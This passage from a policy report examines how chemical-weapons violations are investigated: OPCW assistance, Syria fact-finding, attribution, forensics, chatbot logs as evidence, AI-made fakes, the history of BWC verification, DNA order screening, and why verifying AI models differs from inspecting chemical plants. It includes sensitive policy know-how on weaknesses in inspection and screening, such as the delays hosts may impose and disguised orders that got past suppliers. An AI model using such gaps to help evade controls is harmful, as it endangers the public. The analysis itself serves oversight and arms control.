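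A state that believes it is the victim of an attack can invite the OPCW to check its findings. Britain did this after the attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. An OPCW team collected its own samples later that month, and on 12 April, 39 days after the attack, the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. The process needed only Britain's consent.

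The OPCW's technical assistance quickly settled the scientific question, but the OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack and left that political question to governments. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that Britain treated the case as a national criminal investigation and demanded answers from Russia without following the Article IX procedure. British prosecutors charged two Russian men that September, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

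Ukraine has received three such visits, and all three confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control agent that police may use but that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. Ammon News' *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention* dates the reports to November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. The reports are good evidence that CS was present, but a sample doesn't show which army released it.

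Governments disagree about whether the OPCW may also name the perpetrators. In October 2025, Rampling argued for Britain in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that its staff should do so under existing mandates. The following March, Arias told the Council that a 2018 decision ordered his staff to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and that doing so in any other country would require a new decision. His reading fits the text better, because the paragraph that creates the task names Syria. But the same decision lets the OPCW lend technical expertise to a state investigating an attack on its own territory, so its specialists could help Ukrainian investigators reach a conclusion that Ukraine would then announce.

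Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons, and it requested its own technical assistance visit on 7 July 2025. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), OPCW staff responded the same day and sent written questions two weeks later, which Russia answered in September. Russia and the OPCW staff were still discussing legal and technical points in early 2026. The requesting state's consent is necessary to get a team into the field, but this case suggests it may not be enough.

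### Fact-finding: Syria

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission has worked on Syria since 2014. Trapp reports that the Director-General created it under his general authority and with the Syrian government's consent, because member states were reluctant to use the treaty's formal investigations. This allowed inspectors to start work without a vote. But member states had not negotiated the mission's terms of reference, which made it easier for critics to accuse it of bias. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but, as the International Peace Institute (2017) points out, had no mandate to say who.

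Inspectors gained much better access to Syrian sites after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026 they visited 20 of the more than 100 sites that may have been involved in the old weapons programme. Samples from some of them contained traces of nerve agents. The new authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Koblentz reports that in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of weapons that the Assad government had never declared. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026).

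Evidence can be lost even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that 75 undeclared gas cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria to leave them in place, but the area was too dangerous to visit that year. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found only what may have been parts of the cylinders. If the contents had mattered to a criminal case, prosecutors would have lost that evidence because of the five-month delay.

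### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

No state has asked for a challenge inspection, although it is the treaty's strongest tool against a government that refuses to cooperate. Trapp thinks that governments feared the political risks and that a failed inspection might discredit the procedure.

The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which might reveal a spy or an intercepted message. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence and may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The Council can also consider billing the accuser for an abusive request.

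The voting rule is probably not the main obstacle. In 2013 the Council let member states name suspected sites in Syria for inspection, and the Council could not stop those inspections. According to Trapp, no state used this stronger right either.

Inspectors would also have trouble catching small operations through challenge inspections. The treaty lets the host government keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the border. That is too short to dismantle a factory but ample time to remove a few flasks and a computer, although traces of the chemicals might remain.

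### Investigations of alleged use and the UN Secretary-General

After a suspected chemical attack, a member state can request an investigation of alleged use. The Director-General sends a team as soon as it is safe, and must explain any delay beyond 24 hours. The team may enter affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps, collect samples, and interview victims, witnesses and medical staff. It submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final one within 30 days. The report must include any clue to the weapon's origin, such as an impurity in a sample. In 2019, Trapp found that no state had ever invoked this procedure under the treaty, for much the same reasons that none had requested a challenge inspection.

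The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism that also covers biological weapons, and any UN member can ask him to use it. It matters most where the CWC does not reach. If an attack involves a state outside the CWC, or happens in territory that no CWC member controls, the treaty requires the OPCW to cooperate with the Secretary-General and to lend its resources if he asks.

In March 2013, before Syria joined the CWC, its government requested a UN investigation but then spent months arguing over the scope. The team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, only reached Damascus in August. It was there on 21 August when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The team negotiated a ceasefire and collected samples within days. On 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack, the UN published its finding that sarin had been used, but the team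 had no mandate to identify the attackers.

### Attribution and referral

In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the people and governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In late 2017, after it held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia repeatedly vetoed the mechanism's renewal, and it closed.

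The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to create their own team. The full membership can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, and no country has a veto. Trapp records that some opponents regarded the decision as an illegitimate amendment to the treaty. The dispute helps explain why members have not extended the team's work to other countries.

The team's fifth report, which the OPCW published on 22 January 2026, took 21 months to prepare. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The victims waited more than nine years for this finding, which came after Assad had lost power.

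The OPCW is not a court and cannot refer cases to the International Criminal Court, but it can pass evidence to a UN body that prepares cases on Syria for national prosecutors. Member states can restrict an offending state's rights, as they did when they suspended Syria's voting rights, or refer a grave case to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. The Assembly can only recommend action, and Russia or any other permanent member of the Council can veto a binding measure there.

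### Emergency help for victims

A country that has suffered a chemical attack can ask the OPCW for detectors, protective equipment, decontamination supplies, antidotes and medical treatment. Under OPCW's *Article X*, the Director-General has 12 hours to pass the request to states that have volunteered help and 24 hours to start an investigation. The investigation should take no more than 72 hours, though he can extend it. The Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help.

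If every stage took its full time, that decision would come about six days after the request. Severe nerve-agent poisoning can kill within minutes, so the first victims would depend on local hospitals. If there is enough proof of victims and an urgent need, the Director-General may send emergency aid before the Council decides. Still, international help is better suited to replacing exhausted supplies, caring for survivors and preparing for a second attack.

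The OPCW can also train local responders in advance. By March 2026, donors had given €8.2 million to a fund that helps Ukraine protect itself against chemical attacks, and the OPCW had spent €3.4 million of it. The training teaches emergency crews to collect evidence as well as protect themselves, because they often reach the scene long before any inspector.

### What a sample can prove

Inspectors collect samples of soil, air, munition fragments, and blood, urine or tissue from victims. They also take control samples from unaffected ground nearby to see whether a chemical was already common in the area. They seal each container and record everyone who handles it. A gap in this record, called the chain of custody, lets a suspect argue that somebody switched or contaminated the sample.

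The OPCW's laboratory gives the samples new codes and sends them, with control samples, to Designated Laboratories, which are national laboratories that have passed OPCW proficiency tests. Because the organisation can use laboratories in several countries, a government under suspicion has to explain why independent teams got the same results.

The OPCW doesn't always collect the samples itself. In February 2026, five European governments announced that national analyses had found a lethal toxin in samples from the remains of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. The chain of custody matters in such a case because anyone who distrusts those governments can question how they got the samples.

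Identifying a chemical is easier than tracing it to its maker. A group of OPCW advisers spent two years working on how to trace chemicals and published its final report, *Chemical Forensics* (2026), in April. The group studied whether impurities and the proportions of different isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) could show that two samples came from the same batch, or how they were made.

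OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) describes how analysts might express such a match. The analyst calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed match if the samples share a source, divided by its probability if they don't. Suppose the ratio is 1,000, and the other evidence had put the odds of a shared source at 1 to 100. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a shared source. If the other evidence had made a shared source extremely unlikely, it could remain unlikely even after the same match.

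Analysts need to know how much unrelated batches vary to calculate the ratio, but the group found a serious shortage of reference samples of known origin. It proposed a store of published knowledge and a machine-readable database of chemical profiles, partly so that AI could search it. If someone made a known agent by a method that no reference sample covers, perhaps with help from planning software, analysts could still identify the agent but might struggle to trace its source.

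A Turkish specialist told the group that in wartime, heat, missing refrigeration and shortages of sampling kits often ruin blood and tissue samples. He recommended hair and dried blood, which local health workers can collect and store without keeping them cold.

### AI conversations and laboratory logs as evidence

Chatbot conversations might show investigators what a chemical's owner meant to do with it, which laboratory tests can't do even when they identify the chemical. This makes the conversations unusually valuable evidence under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines chemical weapons largely by their purpose. For example, if a man with a few bottles of an industrial chemical says he runs a cleaning business, his questions to a chatbot about a railway station's ventilation could show that he had another use in mind.

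The conversation shows what someone typed into an account, but prosecutors would still have to prove who was using it, from payment records, internet addresses or the suspect's own devices. They should also ask which version of the model produced the answers, since a newer one may respond differently to the same question. Companies can make tampering detectable by calculating a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Investigators need to act quickly because users delete conversations and companies eventually erase them. American law lets investigators require a company to keep existing records for a renewable 90-day period while they obtain a court order.

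Records from a remote laboratory could be stronger evidence, because they connect a customer's instructions to a physical substance. If the laboratory kept a sample of its product, chemists can compare the sample's impurities with those in the agent used in the attack. A match would support both the digital record and the chemical analysis, and forging both would be difficult.

Different investigators would have very different access to these records.

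| Investigator | How they could get the records | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Police where the company is based | A court order, or voluntary disclosure in an emergency | They need grounds to suspect a crime |
| Police in another country | A request between governments, or a direct order where an agreement allows it | Requests between governments can take months |
| OPCW inspectors | From the state that holds them or a willing company; during an inspection, they can also ask to see records on site | They can't compel a company, and the data may be in another country |
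| A UN Secretary-General's team | From cooperating states and companies | It has no power to compel either |

Some governments have made the second route faster. British police can send certain orders directly to American companies under an agreement in force since 2022. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order many kinds of online service provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. Whether a chatbot or remote laboratory counts as such a provider may depend on how its service works.

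None of these routes is much use against a government that runs a model on its own computers. Investigators would need a defector, an intelligence source or access to the machines, and getting that access would probably require a challenge inspection.

### Fabricated images and false allegations

False claims about chemical attacks predate generative AI. Syria and its allies spent years denying well-documented attacks and blaming others. Roul (2025), in *State Disinformation, Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation*, argues that AI has made such campaigns cheaper and more convincing by producing fake videos, documents and testimony. The essay doesn't identify a particular AI-made fake of a chemical attack, so it is better evidence that such fakes could mislead an investigation than that they already have.

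The Sudan case shows how fakes could mislead investigators. Journalists at The Washington Post examined videos, photographs, documents and messages that appeared to show the army making and testing chlorine bombs. A former OPCW official told The National that some of the photographs showed chlorine's yellow-green colour. Another former investigator thought the material was consistent with a weapons programme but insufficient to show that anyone had used chlorine, and said investigators would need to ask witnesses what they had felt, smelt and seen. His caution is sensible even when nobody has reason to doubt the pictures, because an image generator can easily produce a yellow-green cloud.

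Fabricating a whole attack is much harder than faking images of one. The forger would need contaminated soil, victims with the right traces in their blood, medical records and witnesses whose separate accounts agree. Fake images are therefore most dangerous before inspectors arrive, when a government may be deciding whether to retaliate. They are also more useful in places inspectors can't reach.

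A guilty government can exploit the same doubts by dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. Investigators can answer that claim by finding the original file, comparing buildings and shadows with satellite images, and looking for other recordings of the same event. False reports could also overwhelm investigators. Ukraine alone has reported more than 10,000 alleged violations since 2022, and three OPCW visits could examine only a few of them.

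Roul suggests that the OPCW adopt AI tools to detect fakes, work with independent fact-checkers, record evidence on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter) and penalise states that spread disinformation. Fact-checkers could help immediately. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a video since it was registered, but not that the scene was real. Penalties would require agreement among governments that already dispute the OPCW's findings on Syria, and a government might try to use the penalties against its critics.

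### When the attacker is not a state

If someone releases a toxic gas in a railway station, fire crews move people out and wash off the chemical, and doctors treat symptoms before they know what it is. Police need samples from the scene, so crews should bag and label victims' clothes instead of throwing them away. Detectives then trace the chemical, ask AI companies for emergency disclosure and contact foreign police through INTERPOL. The country's National Authority can ask the OPCW for specialists, laboratory analysis or medical supplies.

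The OPCW's role is to support that work. OPCW (2026) cites an Executive Council decision that recognises the value of helping states investigate and prosecute non-state actors. Member states discuss these issues in a working group on terrorism, which considered the combination of drones and toxic chemicals in October 2025. A country with good forensic laboratories may want only independent confirmation of its findings, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning, while a poorer country may need help with almost every stage of an investigation.

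If police stop a plot in time, they may not need the OPCW. In June 2018, a foreign intelligence service's tip about suspicious online purchases led German police to arrest a man in Cologne who had made ricin, a Schedule 1 toxin. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020. The tip was very important, but Germany's own police searched the flat, its scientists identified the poison and its prosecutors proved what it was for.

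The rules on emergency assistance have a gap when a terrorist group makes a credible threat. Article X covers a state that has suffered a chemical attack, whoever carried it out, but its wording on threats mentions only the actions of other states. The Director-General could still offer technical advice, and individual governments could send equipment without waiting for the Council.

The arrangement also depends on the police being able to reach the scene, and they could not in the parts of Syria where the Islamic State group was fighting. The group fired a blister agent at the town of Marea in September 2015, but the OPCW's attribution team did not name it as the perpetrator until February 2024. In a similar case today, the Secretary-General could send a team sooner, but the team would still need safe passage from whoever controlled the area.

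## What do chemical and biological arms control teach about cooperation?

Chemical companies accept foreign inspectors in their plants under rules that they helped to write and that protect their trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspections. A long attempt to add them collapsed in 2001, partly because the United States feared they would expose its companies' secrets. Firms that make synthetic DNA have built their own screening scheme, and governments are starting to make screening compulsory. Much of this experience is useful for dealing with AI companies, but an AI model is far easier to copy and hide than a chemical plant.

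### How industry helped to design chemical inspections

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in Geneva through the 1980s. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft that would have opened a very wide range of sites to inspection at short notice. This alarmed chemical companies, because an inspector who saw how a firm made a profitable product might tell a competitor, and a false accusation could do lasting damage to a firm's reputation.

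The companies also had reasons to help. Iraq was using poison gas against Iran, some of it made with imported chemicals, and the industry did not want the public to blame it. Companies preferred a treaty to a growing patchwork of national export controls. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan sent experts to advise the negotiators. In September 1989 industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and publicly supported a ban.

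Their most practical help was with trial inspections. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries rehearsed inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia in February 1989. Officials played the foreign inspectors, the plant's staff played the hosts, and governments reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The rehearsals showed how many days an inspection took and which records the inspectors needed. They also tested whether inspectors could confirm that a plant was not making a banned chemical, without themselves learning the recipe for its lawful product. The inspectors usually could, by comparing purchases with output and checking whether the equipment suited the declared process.

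Britain ran practice inspections at its own secret military sites and concluded that inspectors could do their work if the hosts had some control over what they saw. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand for unrestricted access, and the final treaty adopted the British approach, known as managed access.

American industry stayed involved after the treaty was finished. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main trade association lobbied in favour. It warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members.

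### How the OPCW protects secrets

During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the analysis reveals nothing about other products. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

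No country has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence that companies can tolerate inspections comes from routine visits. The OPCW has made more than 4,000 routine visits to industry since 1997, including about 240 a year before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection. At the pre-pandemic rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they visit the more dangerous ones much more often. Routine inspections make a false declaration risky, but they can't give much assurance about a particular plant in a particular year.

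The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs to do its job. It sorts confidential material into three levels of sensitivity, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes about leaks. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the Commission's 20 members serve as independent experts for two-year terms. Current members come from countries that often distrust one another, including China, Iran, Russia, Germany and Britain.

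These protections have limits. Under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable if an employee leaks a secret. The Commission considers disputes between states, or between a state and the OPCW, so a company that suspects a leak has to persuade its government to take up the case.

Secrecy can also weaken an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors send samples to laboratories abroad, but the US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample leave the United States. If every country did this, the OPCW would lose the independent analysis that makes its findings hard to dismiss.

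### What AI companies could borrow

AI companies have similar worries, because a model's weights are worth a great deal to a competitor and the logs of customers' conversations are full of private information. Several features of chemical inspections have plausible equivalents for AI.

| Concern | At a chemical plant | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the main secret | Inspectors check equipment and accounts without taking the recipe | Inspectors question the model on the company's premises without copying its weights |
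| Hiding what is irrelevant | The host covers screens and removes papers | The company strips names and unrelated conversations from the logs |
| Preventing a staged visit | Inspectors pick buildings at random | Inspectors pick the test questions and log entries |
| Revealing as little as possible | Instruments report only whether listed chemicals are present | Software reports only whether the model gave prohibited help |
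| Dealing with a refusal | The host offers other evidence | The company offers other evidence, such as a supervised demonstration |

Inspectors would learn much more by testing a company's safeguards than by reading its logs. Suppose a safeguard fails on 2 per cent of dangerous requests. If inspectors try 300 such requests and the failures are independent, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^300, or about 99.8 per cent. Now suppose ten of a company's billion users are planning an attack, and inspectors read the logs of 10,000 users chosen at random. The chance that those logs include any of the ten is about 1 in 10,000. Reading logs at random would invade many people's privacy for almost no benefit. Inspectors could more usefully check how the company handled the accounts it had already flagged.

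The American and British AI institutes already test some companies' models by agreement, so outside access is possible. The chemical experience also shows the value of rehearsing inspections before negotiating. An AI company and a government could stage a trial inspection in a few weeks, using invented customer data, to find out which secrets were really at risk.

### Why the BWC has no inspections

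The BWC bans biological weapons under much the same general purpose criterion as the CWC, but its members never agreed on how to check compliance. When governments negotiated it around 1970, the United States had already renounced biological weapons, and many armies saw little use for them. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and Western governments preferred a ban without inspections to no ban. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty took effect.

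Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, set up a new organisation to visit some of them, and allowed members to request an investigation of a suspected breach.

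In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not rescue it. It gave three main reasons:

- **Detection.** The protocol would not have made Washington more confident of catching a country that cheated.
- **Secrets.** Visits could have exposed American biodefence work and the confidential business information of drug and biotechnology companies.
- **Export controls.** The protocol might have weakened the controls that the Australia Group coordinates, which some developing countries wanted to end.

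The argument that biological weapons programmes are harder to detect than chemical ones has some force. A chemical programme needs tonnes of material to supply an army, and inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, whereas a biological programme can grow its stock from one vial and sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. The equipment is also ordinary, and *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) notes that earlier efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. Supporters of the protocol replied that it never promised proof, that visits would have made cheating harder and more expensive, and that American negotiators had themselves pressed for some of the limits that weakened those visits.

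The argument about secrets is less convincing, because the chemical industry had faced the same problem and found a compromise. Several countries held practice visits during the biological talks, but the American drug industry remained hostile. Drug companies may have had more to lose, since a thief can carry off a valuable microbe in a tube. They also had less reason to support the protocol, because it didn't threaten them with the export losses that worried chemical firms.

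The talks needed every member's agreement, so the American decision ended them. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes that some delegations wanted to continue and could have without the consensus rule.

### Yearly reports that nobody checks

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The treaty doesn't mention these reports, members face no penalty for failing to send one, and no international body checks them for accuracy.

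Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members sent a report, but participation has since improved. According to CBW Events, 117 of the 189 members (62 per cent) had sent one in 2025 by 9 December, the sixth record year in a row. Even if every member reported, governments would learn only what others chose to disclose. The Soviet Union, for example, sent in reports while it was running its secret programme.

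The BWC also has little money. Its staff estimated that a proposed working group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's budget. The whole budget is therefore about $2 million, compared with €83 million for the OPCW.

### The current talks

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. Arms Control Today (2024) attributes this renewed interest partly to Russia's 2022 accusations of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine. The treaty has no inspectors, so no neutral body could settle the accusations.

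The group has since drafted plans for three new bodies. One would discuss verification, perhaps for 20 days a year. Another would help poorer members with money and training. The third would give scientific advice, as the Scientific Advisory Board has done for the OPCW since the 1990s.

The scientific body would have two parts: a large group open to all members, which would report every year, and a small committee of experts. In February 2024 a network of science academies rehearsed a meeting of such a body, with AI as its subject. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the two-day exercise in Trieste, where 38 people from 32 countries suggested a plain guide to AI for diplomats and a temporary expert group on protein-design software, which someone could misuse to design toxins. The exercise showed that scientists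 from many countries could have a useful discussion, but it was a poor test of the politics because the organisers chose the participants and nobody had to agree on recommendations.

Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, also matter to the OPCW because both the BWC and the CWC cover them. In December 2025 Iran argued that the BWC should leave aside new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect, because they belong under the CWC. CBW Events points out that if chemical negotiators reasoned the same way, such developments would fall outside both treaties. An AI tool that designs toxic proteins would be especially likely to fall into that gap.

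By the end of the August 2026 session, members had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But any member can still reject the whole package, and the remaining disputes are among the oldest. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Some members want easier access to materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

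Verification is also unsettled. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus in February on creating the verification group. But the United States wanted to confine it to the treaty's first two articles, which deal with possessing and destroying weapons, while many others wanted a broader scope. Russia and Iran have objected most persistently in the talks as a whole, and Russia has blocked any substantive annual meeting since 2023 through a dispute about observers.

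The working group's last session was due to begin on 7 December 2026, and a conference in 2027 was to decide on its proposals. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an older treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, an obvious choice.

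### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treated the announcement as an opening for diplomacy.

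Little followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two of the speech's 58 minutes and that the government published no plan. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it to AI. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper was from Iran and covered a different subject.

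DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, and Georgetown Security Studies Review makes a fair case that software could analyse verification data much faster than people can, but the software would still need data to analyse. The OPCW can consider using AI on its declarations because the CWC obliges states to submit them. BWC members have no such duty, so a verification system would depend on voluntary reports, public sources and any intelligence governments chose to share.

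Trust would be another difficulty. CBW Events questions whether governments would let a shared system learn from classified information that it might later reveal, or accept an accusation from software that can't show how it reached its answer. An accused government would demand evidence that people could check, which would still require inspectors and samples.

### How DNA companies screen orders

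DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units, and a customer can order a stretch by sending a company the sequence. In a typical check, the company first confirms who the customer is and whether they work somewhere with a plausible need. Software then compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a biologist decides whether the order makes sense, asks the customer to explain it if necessary, and can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

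The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promised to screen orders long before any law required it. They wanted to prevent a disaster that would harm the whole industry, but screening costs money, and a competitor can save by skipping it. Some firms outside the consortium do little screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, now offers free screening software, which removes part of the cost.

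In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers' screening by placing disguised orders for harmless pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, after informing the FBI. Thirty-six sent the pieces. Turning them into a virus would take considerable skill, but the screening should have caught the orders.

In a test published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. Some screening programs missed many of them. The team warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

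The Microsoft team also found a way to publish without helping attackers. IBBIS keeps the sensitive data and gives it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The OPCW could use the same arrangement for lists of predicted poisons. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind is trying a prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, without harming how they work, so that a DNA company can recognise them. The mark helps only if the designer uses software that adds it.

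### Voluntary checks become law

American policy on screening changed twice in 18 months. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and they missed their 90-day deadline. The replacement came on 5 November 2026.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, explains that scientists with US federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, by October 2027. Experts welcomed it but criticised it for not covering privately funded buyers or machines already in use. They also doubted that the federal standards institute has the money to oversee it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy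 covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can extend the rules to everyone and that a suitable text already exists.

The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory in the EU, and Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will adopt them to keep their American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but much less so for small firms that sell only at home.

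*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets two demanding goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even meeting the second goal would leave a serious gap if suppliers worked alone. If 90 per cent of suppliers would refuse a certain order and a plotter approached five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If the first supplier to refuse warned the others, the chance would fall to little more than 10 per cent. Sharing refusals could therefore do more good than modestly improving every supplier's screening software.

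### What a chemical version would need

A similar scheme for chemistry could start with companies that make molecules to order, including remote laboratories, because they know exactly what the customer wants. They would need five things:

1. **A common list.** It should describe families of dangerous molecules as well as individual ones. OPCW specialists could help to write it and a trusted body could keep the sensitive parts secret.
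2. **Shared software.** A small company should be able to check an order without employing an expert on chemical weapons.
3. **Trained reviewers.** A chemist has to decide whether a flagged order is a weapon, a pesticide or a possible medicine.
4. **A way to share refusals.** Companies would need legal protection and rules for removing innocent customers.
5. **Regular tests.** Independent teams should place realistic but safe orders and report which kinds of check fail.

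Screening small molecules would be harder than screening DNA. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4^100 possible versions, about 10^60, so a close match to a virus is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Similarity between small molecules is a much poorer guide to what they do, because moving a few atoms can turn a poison into something harmless, and two very different structures can have the same effect on the body.

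A DNA order often describes what the buyer wants to make, whereas a chemical order may be for an ingredient with dozens of lawful uses, and the supplier never sees the finished product. Thousands of companies sell such ingredients, so persuading most of them to join a screening program would take far longer than it did with DNA firms. Drug companies would also object to showing a new molecule to an outside screening service before patenting it.

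Chemists also cannot easily copy DeepMind's hidden mark. At many positions in a protein, a designer can choose between alternatives that work equally well, and those choices can carry a signal. A small molecule offers no such choices, because changing an atom makes a different substance.

Chemistry has one advantage because quantity matters, since a toxic chemical doesn't multiply as a microbe does. An order for kilograms of an unfamiliar compound is more informative to a reviewer than an order for milligrams, so a first version could apply stricter checks to larger orders, as the CWC does with its thresholds.

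### Where the comparison with AI fails

OPCW inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and could check the work by weighing the stocks and seeing the empty bunkers. They couldn't confirm the destruction of a dangerous AI model this way, because its weights fit on a few storage drives and are easy to copy exactly. A company can delete its own copy but can't prove that no other exists. Controls on a model therefore have to work before anyone publishes or steals it, whereas controls on chemicals can still work after production.

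A model also leaves no physical sample to test. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in a plant's pipes after its owners have cleaned them. A chatbot's answer survives only in records that the company or the user can delete, and the developer of a downloaded model has no such records. Inspectors could confirm that a model on a company's servers is identical to the one the company declared, but this would not reveal a second model elsewhere. They could count the chips in large data centres, although this would miss small specialised programs like the one that Urbina's group used to design toxic molecules.

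A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a small team of inspectors could visit them all every year, which the OPCW can't do with 5,000 chemical sites. But this concentration also makes a treaty harder to agree on. Dozens of countries had plants that the CWC would open to inspection, so governments accepted much the same burden they asked of others. Inspections of leading AI companies would fall almost entirely on the United States and China, which see each other as rivals in this technology.

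Lewis is pessimistic for this reason. He argues that an agreement without China would have limited value, that governments need a shared sense of danger like the one after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China might use talks to slow its competitor. He also opposes letting companies take part as governments' equals, in case the negotiations turn into seminars. The first three points are hard to dismiss. The chemical talks suggest a middle course on the role of companies. Governments made the decisions, and industry used its own plants to show them which inspections would work.

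Chemical firms cooperated partly because a treaty protected their exports. AI companies might similarly accept inspections to protect their sales, if large customers or governments refused to buy from companies that didn't. The threat of losing sales would influence a company that sells access to its model, but not a developer who gives one away or a government that builds its own.

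## Which new mechanisms have been proposed, and would they work?

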